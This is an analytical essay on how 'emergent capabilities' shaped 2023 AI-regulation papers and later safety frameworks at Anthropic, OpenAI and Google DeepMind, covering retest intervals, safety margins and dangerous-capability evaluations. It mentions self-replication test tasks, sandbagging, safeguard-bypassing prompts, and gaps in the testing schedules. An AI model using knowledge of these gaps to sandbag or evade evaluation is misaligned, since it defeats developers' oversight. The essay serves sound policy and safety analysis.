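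OpenAI can fairly say that it claimed less than many readers assumed. The section's title refers only to a "potential" for risky behaviour, and its text reports a negative result and lists the test's main weaknesses. The decision to run the test also doesn't depend on sudden jumps in capability. If larger models can do things that smaller ones can't, and there are good theoretical reasons to fear one of those things, a developer should test each new model for it, even when progress is smooth and the previous model failed to do it.

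This defence doesn't apply to the sentence about existing evidence of "such emergent behavior". OpenAI could have written, based on its references and its own test, that models learn to represent people's goals from text, that some researchers expected larger models to plan and deceive, and that ARC had found early versions of GPT-4 bad at the one form of power-seeking it tested.

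## Two 2023 papers by several developers on unexpected capabilities

Within four months of GPT-4's release, two papers with authors from several AI companies cited unforeseen capabilities as a reason for new rules. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explained how developers should test their models for dangerous abilities. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments would have to make sure developers did this testing. Neither paper reports new experiments, and both rely heavily on the 2022 papers from Anthropic and Google for evidence that capabilities are hard to foresee.

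### Who signed them

The May paper had 21 authors. Ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one, Jack Clark, at Anthropic. Clark was also the last-named author on Anthropic's 2022 paper on predictability and surprise. Paul Christiano came from the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4, and the rest came from universities and policy institutes.

The July paper has 24 authors. Three worked at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. Two more had ties to OpenAI: one lists it among three affiliations, and the other worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. None of the 24 was from Anthropic. Seven of them also co-wrote the other paper.

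Anderljung and colleagues state that authorship of their paper implies neither agreement with every claim nor an employer's endorsement, although OpenAI presents the paper as a publication on its website (*Frontier AI regulation*, 2023). In a short summary also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager accept that readers may suspect a paper co-written by AI companies' employees of favouring those companies, and they call this suspicion healthy.

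### The words they use

Neither paper settles on one term. The table gives the main wordings, the studies cited for them and the sense that fits best.

| Place | Wording | Support cited | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, introduction | "new and hard-to-forecast capabilities", some of them unintended | Ganguli and colleagues | Untargeted, plus a claim of surprise |
| Same, on future systems | "dangerous emergent capabilities" | None | Unclear |
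| Same, on the most advanced models | "often unforeseen by their developers" | Wei and colleagues | Scale-threshold, plus a claim of surprise |
| Same, on released models | "Unanticipated behaviours" | None | Newly observed and interaction |
| Anderljung and colleagues, abstract | Capabilities "can arise unexpectedly" | None | Unclear |
| Same, definition of frontier AI | "dangerous, emergent capabilities" | None | Untargeted |
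| Same, on scale | Capabilities improve "quite suddenly" | Wei and colleagues, and three other works | Sharp scaling |
| Same, on released models | "unaccounted-for capability jumps" | Examples of fine-tuning | None of the scale senses |

"Often unforeseen by their developers" is a claim about what developers expected, but Wei and colleagues collected finished models' scores and did not ask developers what they had foreseen.

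Shevlane and colleagues distinguish the two senses of "emergence" more carefully in their list of limitations. They use "capability overhang" for abilities that a model already has but that researchers haven't noticed. Their example is GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed how much better it did when it wrote out its reasoning. They use "emergence" for abilities that appear only at greater scale, which make it harder to forecast a large model's results from small ones.

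Anderljung and colleagues are less consistent. They define frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They acknowledge, as Rogers and Luccioni point out, that this danger criterion is vague. They exclude narrow models, however dangerous, because these could lead to "intended (or at least foreseen) harms". One of their examples is a drug-discovery system that researchers had set to look for toxic molecules. "Emergent" in this passage must therefore mean roughly "unintended".

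But in a footnote on chemical weapons, they cite the same system, which identified more than 40,000 candidate molecules, as evidence that dangerous capabilities are "starting to emerge". The researchers had asked the system for such molecules, so "emerge" can only mean that the capability now exists. The distinction between intended and unexpected capabilities has some legal importance, because Anderljung and colleagues think it is much easier to hold developers liable for a model they built to be dangerous.

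### The unexpected capabilities problem

Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons why frontier AI is hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably and undetected", developers can't reliably stop a released model from causing harm, and models spread quickly once somebody has built them. They call the first the unexpected capabilities problem. It includes surprises during training and surprises after release, and their evidence for the two is very different.

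During training, a specific ability may improve suddenly while the overall loss falls smoothly. The examples given are modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock), unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Wei is the first author of three of the four works cited for this claim, so the citations amount to much less than four independent findings.

None of these abilities is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues say that the models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety.

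A footnote gives better evidence of surprise. Forecasters had predicted how quickly models would improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models beat the predictions. GPT-4 then did better still. These forecasts make the surprise measurable, but the forecasters were wrong about the speed of progress, and scores can rise smoothly and still beat a forecast.

After a model is released, people find abilities it already had, for example by telling it to think step by step. They also give it new ones by fine-tuning it on more data, connecting it to a search engine or building it into a larger program. Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on her tools. Only the discovery of existing abilities fits the newly observed sense. A customer who fine-tunes a model to detect propaganda is trying to produce that ability,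 even if the result surprises the original developer.

One of their examples is a fault rather than a capability. Years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction, which nobody had documented before. This is good evidence that people can overlook things about a model for years, but not that those things include dangerous abilities.

The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. OpenAI had also written that there was a limit to what it could learn in a lab.

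Anderljung and colleagues also worry that, in the longer term, dangerous behaviour might first emerge "in the wild" in a model that had behaved differently in testing. This claim is about behaviour rather than capabilities, and the three works they cite for it are theoretical.

### Their answer to the "mirage" paper

About two months before the July paper, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sharp jumps come from the choice of metric. Anderljung and colleagues reply in an appendix that they don't think this "comprehensively disproves" the claim that capabilities emerge. They begin with Wei's argument that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. They add the example of a self-driving car, which either crashes or doesn't.

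They also argue that even if some partial-credit score would predict the exact-match score, a forecaster has to choose it from many candidates, and different choices lead to different predictions. Suppose the question is how many 60-seat buses it takes to carry 180 people. One model answers 4. Another multiplies instead of dividing and answers 10,800. The first model is far ahead if the score measures distance from the right answer, 3. But a score that counts mistakes in the method would find only one in the second model's answer, and that model may be closer to getting such questions right.

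This is a real difficulty, especially the first time anyone tries to forecast a given ability. But a developer can try several partial-credit scores on the models it already has and see which scores would have predicted the later results. OpenAI had already forecast how well GPT-4 would do on programming problems.

That forecast doesn't appear in the appendix, but Shevlane and colleagues cite the report that contains it when they recommend that developers study weaker models and try to forecast how the next one will do on dangerous-capability tests. Anderljung and colleagues also want more research on prediction, and they list small-scale experiments before training among the practices that might become standard for frontier models. Both groups therefore treat prediction as difficult but worth attempting, a more moderate position than "unpredictably" suggests.

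### The argument, step by step

Neither paper sets out its reasoning in numbered steps, but the argument from unexpected capabilities to testing goes roughly like this:

1. New models have capabilities that their developers did not predict.
2. Some of those capabilities will be dangerous enough to cause severe harm.
3. Once a developer has released a model, it may be too late to prevent the harm.
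4. Tests before release would find at least some of the dangerous capabilities.
5. So developers should test their models before release, and outsiders should check that they do.

The third premise has fairly good support that doesn't involve emergence. After Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted it on several websites within a week. People had also repeatedly found prompts that got around developers' safeguards.

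The second premise was mainly a forecast. Apart from the system that searched for toxic molecules, Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who connected a language model to the internet and a remotely controlled laboratory. Those researchers reported that in some cases the model would outline and carry out workable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey measured opinion, so it isn't evidence that any particular ability will appear.

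The meaning of "emergent" mostly affects the first and fourth premises.

In the sharp scaling sense, the first premise means that an ability can go from almost nothing to strong between one model and the next. Google's curves support this for some harmless tasks, subject to the dispute about metrics, but neither paper shows such a curve for a dangerous ability. If dangerous abilities do behave this way, the conclusion follows easily, because a clean result on the last model gives little reassurance about the next, and testers can find the new ability once they have a model to test. The argument also supports testing partway through training, which both papers recommend.

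In the scale-threshold sense of "emergent", larger models have abilities that smaller ones lack, but the developer may be able to predict them. Suppose three models, each ten times the size of the one before, succeed in 5%, 15% and 25% of attempts at a dangerous task, and the developer considers anything above 33% unacceptable. If the trend continues, the fourth model will succeed in about 35% of attempts. This forecast gives the developer more reason to test the model than it would have without one, because the result will probably be close to the limit. The conclusion therefore holds even without a sudden jump in ability, but the words "did not predict" must be removed. A developer with this forecast should also probably act before it trains the fourth model, for example by training a smaller model instead, as Shevlane and colleagues suggest.

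The first premise is nearly certain if it means only that models have abilities their developers didn't aim at, since nobody trains a language model separately for each thing it can do. So a regulator can't judge a model safe by looking at its intended use. Anderljung and colleagues make a similar point against relying only on rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement. But knowing that an ability was untargeted doesn't help a developer decide when to test for it, so the reason for testing before release has to come from the third premise.

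The cited cases support the first premise best in the "newly observed" sense, but they also weaken the fourth premise. If researchers needed many months to find out how well GPT-3 could reason in steps, earlier tests had missed this ability. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 reveals a hidden ability. A team that tries 10,000 varied prompts has about a 10% chance of finding it, while a million users who try one prompt each are almost certain to find it.

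Given these numbers, testing a model before release is still worthwhile, but the case for releasing it gradually and continuing to test it is stronger. Both papers recommend this. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light risk assessment every three months or so and keeping the ability to withdraw a model quickly, for instance by not making it freely downloadable until doing so seems safe. They also propose a monitoring period of perhaps a year if the first tests find no severe risk but leave serious doubt.

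In the interaction sense, the developer has to test the model together with whatever it will interact with. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models with and without additions such as tools and other models. They also point out that a model might later use other models that don't exist yet, a combination nobody can test before release. Testing before release therefore covers only the combinations that the developer can foresee and build. For the others, someone has to evaluate the system again when the model gets access to new tools.

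### Where a change of meaning breaks it

The argument works at least partly under every sense of "emergent", but only if the sense stays the same throughout. The discovery about step-by-step reasoning supports the first premise because it shows that GPT-3 had abilities nobody had noticed. A reader who then takes "emergent" to mean "appearing with scale" will conclude that only the next, larger model needs testing, and not GPT-3, where the ability had gone unnoticed.

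Anderljung and colleagues come close to this mistake when they discuss which models to regulate. They suggest, as one option, exempting models trained with fewer than about 10^26 calculations, a limit that perhaps no model had reached at the time. This limit is sensible if dangerous abilities come with scale, and developers can tell in advance whether a planned model will exceed it. It is harder to justify if the abilities come from fine-tuning, new prompts and tools, which people can also use on smaller models. The same paper lists these methods as a main source of unexpected capabilities.

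They do recognize that someone could download a model below the limit and train it further until the total computing power exceeded the limit, which is part of the difficulty. They therefore suggest minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the limit.

A change from "unpredicted" to "undetected" is easier to miss because the paper uses "unpredictably" and "undetected" together. A developer might fail to predict an ability but detect it on the first afternoon of testing, or might miss an easily predicted ability because nobody looked for it. Unpredictability matters most when a developer decides whether to train a model. When it decides whether to release one, the concern is any dangerous ability that nobody has detected, even if it was predictable.

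### Is late discovery enough?

A defender of the two papers could therefore argue for testing without any claim about jumps or failed forecasts. Developers have repeatedly discovered what their models can do only after releasing them. If one of those discoveries could be very harmful, it makes sense to test before release, as long as the burden of testing is small compared with the harm. Anderljung and colleagues come close to this argument in their summary, where they warn that without intensive testing, dangerous capabilities could remain undetected until it is too late.

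Testing models for unexpected capabilities is probably cheap compared with the damage it could prevent. Shevlane and colleagues count damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars as an extreme risk. Suppose a round of tests costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The tests would prevent $100 million of expected damage, ten times what they cost. They would break even if they lowered the chance by 0.01 percentage points.

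Safety rules in other industries already depend on ways of assessing new products. Shevlane and colleagues mention food, drugs, airliners and cars. Engineers still crash-test new cars, even though they can predict quite well how a car will behave in a crash.

This is a convincing case for testing before release, and it makes the dispute about sharp scaling much less important than the July paper's attention to it suggests. But it doesn't justify everything else in the two papers. Anderljung and colleagues also consider requiring a licence even to develop a frontier model. Their main reasons are that someone could steal a model before its release and that companies use unreleased models internally, and neither depends on capabilities being unexpected. The case for outside oversight also needs a reason to doubt that developers will test thoroughly enough on their own. Late discoveries don't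 provide one, because they show that testing is hard, which would be true for an outside auditor too.

Sharp scaling also still matters for deciding how much testing to do. If dangerous abilities improve gradually, developers can run cheap tests on most models and save the expensive ones for models nearing a dangerous level. Shevlane and colleagues want tests with a wide range of difficulty so that researchers can follow this gradual progress. Such tests work less well if models score near zero on even the easiest questions until the ability appears.

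For the same reason, Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting how much more computing power developers may use to train a new model than they used for the largest model known to be safe. Smaller steps give testers more chances to catch an ability before it becomes strong. They also require developers to train and test more models, most of which will probably be harmless.

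## How company safety frameworks replaced the word with thresholds and test schedules

In September 2023, two months after the paper on regulating frontier AI, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was a safety framework, in which a developer names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and commits to precautions if a model reaches one. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These three companies already had detailed policies when sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to test their models for severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). METR is a non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 at the Alignment Research Center.

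The frameworks put into practice much of what the 2023 papers had asked for. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, credits the frameworks with laying the foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Although the case for testing had relied heavily on unexpected capabilities, the word "emergent" does not appear in the September 2023, October 2024 or February 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy.

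### What is left of the vocabulary

The words "unforeseen" and "unknown" are also absent from all three versions. "Unexpected" appears only in the 2023 version and "surprising" only in the 2024 one. The 2023 version links to Anthropic's 2022 paper on predictability and surprise, but the word "surprise" occurs only in a web address. The table lists the remaining related wordings, except for a few about government policy.

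| Version | Wording | What it refers to | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | "unexpected capabilities" | A reason to revise the policy | Newly observed |
| 1.0 | "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions" | Conduct that monitoring should catch | A claim of surprise |
| 1.0 | "emergence of dangerous capabilities" | What tests for misuse look for | Scale-threshold, at most |
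| 1.0 | "if extreme misuse issues emerge" | What customers do | None |
| 2.0 (2024) | "surprising advances", twice | Later improvements to a finished model | A claim of surprise |
| 2.0 | capabilities "likely to emerge earlier" | Candidates for the next set of thresholds | Scale-threshold |
| 2.0 | "unpredictable advances", twice | Progress once AI does AI research | A claim of surprise |
| 2.0 | "emerging risks", twice | Risks that evaluations might miss or handle too late | Newly observed |
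| 3.0 (2026) | "unpredictable advances" and "emerging risks" | Only in the notes on the 2024 version | As above |

Most of these uses are ordinary. In "emergence of dangerous capabilities", for instance, "emergence" just means "appearance". The most revealing change is in the 2024 version, where "surprising" describes techniques that people might apply to a model after training and has nothing to do with the model's size.

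In the 2023 version of its framework, Anthropic describes risks from interactions between AI systems without calling them "emergent". It warns that it is difficult to predict what many cooperating AI systems with significant resources could do, and expects this to make its most advanced models very hard to test.

### From a word to a threshold

The 2023 policy sorts precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

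Only the ability to replicate had a numerical threshold. Anthropic planned to give the model tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a program that spreads to poorly protected computers and uses a language model to decide what to do on each. Another was to fine-tune a freely available model so that it insults anyone who asks when its birthday is. The model would have ten tries at each task and pass if it succeeded once. It would reach the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

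Anthropic set the bar low, at one success in ten tries, because it thought a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved easily. Such a model has about a 65% chance of passing a task this way, and one that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance. Testers who gave either model only one try would often see it fail and conclude that it lacked the ability.

A threshold like this makes most of the arguments about the word "emergent" irrelevant. A model that passes 60% of the tasks has reached the threshold whether its ability grew suddenly or gradually, and whether or not anybody trained it for such tasks. The policy also covers what a model could do after further improvements costing less than 1% of what its training cost, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that it behaves well now. But somebody has to think of the dangerous ability and find a way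 to measure it before a threshold can be set.

The 2023 version also explains what Anthropic would do after a positive result. Training could continue if the protections for the next level were ready; otherwise, Anthropic would pause and investigate. If the model turned out to have passed the next level already, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief would need to run it) and consider deleting them. The document also includes a procedure for abilities that are emergent in the sense of being newly observed. If Anthropic learned that it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check whether existing uses were safe.

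### How a retest rule puts a number on surprise

A threshold gives little protection if a model can go far past it between tests. Anthropic therefore promised to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training, and every three months to account for improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods. If a new technique halves the computing power needed for a given result, a developer who also doubles its computing power has four times the effective compute. Anthropic planned to track it through measures such as the loss on a set of test text. In 2022, Anthropic had described this loss as predictable and models' specific abilities as unpredictable. It now used the loss to decide how often to test for those abilities.

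Anthropic also wanted a safety margin, so it aimed to make its tests sensitive enough to trigger a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become a real concern. In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids triggering the warning at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next. Its effective compute can then still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, which gives Anthropic some time to finish its tests while training continues.

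Suppose a model's success rate on some dangerous task rises by 5 percentage points with every doubling of effective compute, and the developer considers 50% unacceptable. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, or 13 points, so the alarm should go off at 37%. A model that scores 36% doesn't set off the alarm, but at the next test, two doublings later, it scores 46% and sets it off before reaching 50%.

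The other two companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's rule, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was to evaluate its leading models at every doubling of effective compute during training. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, adds that OpenAI would first fine-tune the models for the dangerous capabilities, which ARC had been unable to do with GPT-4. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic loosened the second half of its rule in the 2024 version, discussed below. The last column of the table assumes the same 5 points per doubling and counts only the growth in effective compute.

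| Framework | When to test again | Possible rise between tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times the effective compute, and every 3 months | 10 points |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times the effective compute | 5 points |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times the effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 13 points |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times the effective compute, or 6 months of fine-tuning and similar progress | 10 points |

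Google DeepMind calls dangerous levels of capability Critical Capability Levels, and its "early warning evaluations" are tests meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches one. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company's safety margin was to be at least a factor of six. If it were exactly six, a model that narrowly avoided setting off the alarm at one test could reach the dangerous level by the next.

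These intervals are short compared with the gaps between models in the 2022 literature. Google DeepMind estimates that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. The largest GPT-3 model, which scored 80% on addition, was 13.5 times the size of the next largest, which scored 8%. By Google DeepMind's estimate, that gap would span three or four test intervals. If the score rose steadily, it would gain about 19 to 25 points between tests, which is still fast but much less of a shock than 72 points at once.

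However, a testing schedule can't guarantee that scores will rise steadily. More basically, the safety margin is a factor of six in effective compute, but testers see only a score, so somebody has to predict which score lies that far below the dangerous level. If the score on a dangerous task went 1%, 2%, 3%, 80% over four rounds of testing, the developer would have to treat 2% as fine and 3% as alarming to give warning in time, which it could do only if it already knew the shape of the curve.

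The obvious way around this is to use easier tests. Anthropic chose replication tasks that were "simpler precursors" to the full ability, so that a model would start to pass them while it still could not survive on its own in the real world. This may well work, but only if the developer correctly guesses which simpler skills come first.

### What Anthropic changed in 2024

A year later, Anthropic conceded that it couldn't make this prediction well enough. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) includes a note from October 2024 that lists the ways it had fallen short of the first version. Its latest tests had finished three days late. Some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests "were not explicitly designed" to establish the sixfold margin, and Anthropic had relied instead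 on "empirical observations and rough predictions."

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, dropped the sixfold margin. Anthropic explained that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to predict confidently how large a margin should be. The policy kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month deadline to six months, because the shorter deadline had forced teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also tied effective compute more closely to the risks, with a plan to measure it by performance on data relevant to the thresholds, such as coding and science.

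This was partly a retreat, but the new version was stricter in one respect. Under the old rules, Anthropic would strengthen its protections if a model triggered a warning. Under the new ones, it had to argue that the model was far enough below each threshold, and if it couldn't, it would treat the model as having reached that threshold. This is probably the right burden of proof for a developer that can't estimate its safety margin. It also meant that a model could get stronger protections without anyone showing that it was dangerous, as later happened.

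Anthropic used the word "surprising" in the standard it had to meet, which was to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Post-training enhancements are improvements to a finished model, including fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. Anthropic reasoned that somebody might steal the model, or use the company's own fine-tuning service, and apply techniques that became available in the following months. OpenAI had raised the same concern in the GPT-4 system card, which warned of "capability jumps" in an unchanged base model.

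Anthropic also required its testers to make informal forecasts of how much further training and better techniques would improve the results before the next round of tests. An advance would count as surprising if it went well beyond the forecast. Without forecasts, the exception for surprises could excuse almost any failure, since almost any failure surprises the people responsible for it. The first version had also included forecasts before each training run, to inform executives and the board. Such written expectations were missing in 2022. The forecasts would be more useful to outsiders if Anthropic regularly published them with the results.

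### A schedule in months

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 sets no testing interval in effective compute and does not require forecasts of test results. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risks. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it will publish a discussion of how that model affects the latest report.

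How much a capability can rise in six months depends on how fast AI is improving. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power for the leading models grew by an average of about 4.2 times a year, while better algorithms added a factor of 2.8 and post-training enhancements a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35 times a year, or roughly sixfold every six months, the same as the safety margin that Anthropic had just abandoned.

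Version 2.0 also set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, at two years of average progress in one year. At that pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1,000 in a year, or about 32 in six months. If a success rate rises 5 points with each doubling, it would rise by about 13 points between six-monthly reports at the old pace and by 25 points at the faster one. A rule based on the calendar, unlike one based on effective compute, would not require more frequent tests as progress sped up. The promise to discuss significantly more capable models partly makes up for this, although Anthropic decides which models qualify.

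Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, defines the same threshold more precisely. It explains that if models would normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year in effective terms, twice the rate of progress means a factor of 81, which is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic compares the rate with both the pace it would expect and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the acceleration. The test effectively measures surprise, though not under that name, because it compares an outcome with a baseline.

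In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic became less definite about what it would do after a bad result. It had originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. It now says it can't commit to unilaterally following its own recommendations for the industry, though it expects to meet some of them anyway. It promises to delay highly capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic argues that a pause by careful developers would let the least careful ones set the pace. That argument doesn't depend on whether capabilities are predictable, because a developer can have excellent early warning of a dangerous ability and still decide to go ahead.

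### Risks that nobody has named

Thresholds leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* describes a separate workstream for adding new categories of risk "as they emerge, i.e., 'unknown unknowns.'" Here "emerge" means to be newly observed. While OpenAI was still writing the framework, the company's Aleksander Madry explained in a written statement to the US Senate that unknown unknowns are "risks that we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

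OpenAI removed the explicit mention of unknown unknowns when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability now counts only if its harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

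Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once unknown unknowns become known, whereas it previously treated them as a threat before anyone had identified them. He has a point, especially about the requirement that a harm be measurable. Nobody had a test for AI models' ability to reason step by step until people noticed that they could do it, and a dangerous ability could also exist before anyone has a test for it. But the value of a workstream depends on how well its staff actually search. The beta's promise was admirable but vague, and deleting it doesn't prove that OpenAI stopped looking.

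OpenAI's revised framework also lists research categories for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria. Zvi goes through five: long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological threats, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. These categories are a sensible compromise, but they cover risks that OpenAI can describe and can't yet measure well, not risks that it hasn't imagined.

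Some of the dangers on this list had been more prominent before. Madry's statement had listed autonomy and persuasion as priorities alongside cybersecurity and weapons. ARC had tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, and OpenAI had included persuasion among its examples of "risky emergent behaviors". By 2025, OpenAI had made autonomy a subject for research and removed persuasion from its framework. It had also dropped the general category for unfamiliar risks, of which these had been among the first examples.

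In 2023 Anthropic admitted that it didn't expect its tests to be comprehensive, and said it had concentrated on the catastrophes it thought most likely to come first. On paper, version 2.0 of its safety framework went much further, requiring Anthropic to make a "compelling case" for each threshold that it wasn't overlooking any way of causing harm that carried substantial risk.

No one can fully prove this, since the most worrying omissions are those nobody on the team has thought of. Still, the requirement gave reviewers inside and outside the company a claim to challenge. Under version 3.0, a Risk Report must instead explain the criteria Anthropic used to choose which risks to assess. This requirement is easier to meet honestly, but a company can state its criteria clearly and still miss an important risk.

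Version 2.0 also had an intermediate category, for capabilities that Anthropic promised to keep investigating because they might need stronger protections. The company included sophisticated cyberattacks but left out persuasion, which it considered too poorly understood for a commitment.

Google DeepMind's first framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company chose these four areas because its "initial research" indicated that powerful future models would most likely pose risks there. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) acknowledged in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that progress might bring "new risks beyond those posed by present-day models". But an early warning evaluation requires a defined Critical Capability Level, so the scheduled tests did not cover abilities outside the four areas.

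The framework has changed several times since. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, describes it as an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. This matters especially for unnamed risks, because outsiders have no threshold against which to check that judgement.

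### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

All these schedules depend on the assumption that capabilities won't rise too far between tests. Google DeepMind made this assumption explicit in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities won't make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually.

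The assumption that capabilities grow gradually with inputs such as compute and research effort still allows for fast progress. If AI systems start to do much of the research, those inputs could grow very quickly, and capabilities could then change enormously within months. A test schedule based on effective compute therefore fits the assumption better than one based on months.

Their main reason for this assumption is that AI progress so far hasn't looked very discontinuous. They say they need it because they plan to test safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes as they show up, which only works if each generation is a reasonable guide to the next. If AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human labour, they think they would very probably have failed to foresee some major problem.

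Several Google DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2022 and 2023 papers warning of unpredictable capabilities. The company's assumption is compatible with the 2022 claim because the assumption concerns general capability, while the claim concerned single tasks. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, and a model fails each one completely until it reaches a certain size, then does it perfectly. If five tasks make this leap with every doubling of computing power, the average score rises by a steady 5 points per doubling. General progress is then smooth even though each ability appears all at once. Anthropic's 2022 paper had made the same distinction between the average loss and specific abilities.

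Anthropic's note of October 2024 fits less easily with those warnings. In it, Anthropic said the missing safety margin presented minimal risk "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". This claim is about the dangerous capabilities the company was testing for, not average performance across everything a model can do, and the page has no curves to support it. Anthropic could be right about those tests even though other abilities had jumped, and it adds that quantitative predictions may become necessary. But in 2022 it had told policymakers that developers couldn't say precisely which new behaviours would emerge, and by 2024 it was relying on smoothness to excuse a gap in its own testing.

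Smooth general progress can also hide a sharp rise in a model's ability to do dangerous tasks, because many of these tasks fail if any one step fails. Suppose that making a weapon takes five steps, and that a model gets four of them right 90% of the time and the other only 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds at the whole task in about 3% of attempts. If the weak step then improves to 60%, it succeeds in 39%. The average over the five steps has risen only from 73% to 84%, so a developer that followed the average would see moderate progress while the success rate on the whole task grew twelvefold.

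Google DeepMind could be entirely right about continuity and still miss this. A separate record for each step, with a forecast for the weakest one, would help. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy came fairly close to this. It required the company to identify the bottlenecks in each way of causing harm and to estimate how results would change before the next tests.

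## Capabilities that developers said they had not trained for or could not rule out, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had a section on "risky emergent behaviors". OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which can take in and produce speech and images as well as text, for most of what that section covered. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has no section with that title and reports the results under headings that name the ability or the tester.

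| Topic in the GPT-4 card | Heading in the GPT-4o card | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Replicating and acquiring resources | Model autonomy | No success in 100 trials, though it completed some steps |
| Carrying out long tasks | METR assessment | No significant increase over GPT-4 on 86 tasks |
| Situational awareness | Apollo Research assessment | Moderate self-knowledge in answers to questions, weak when acting as an agent |
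| Persuasion | Persuasion | Text barely over the line into "medium" risk |
| Unforeseen risks | External red teaming | More than 100 outside testers looked for new abilities and risks |

The new headings are an improvement because each leads to a result. As with ARC's test of GPT-4, readers could learn little from a score of zero in 100 trials alone. But OpenAI adds that in most attempts GPT-4o completed single steps, such as logging in to a machine, and then lost time on simple mistakes. METR also provides a comparison with GPT-4, whereas OpenAI had included no second model in section 2.9. OpenAI registered its persuasion thresholds in advance, which kept it from changing them after seeing the scores, though they were not a forecast.

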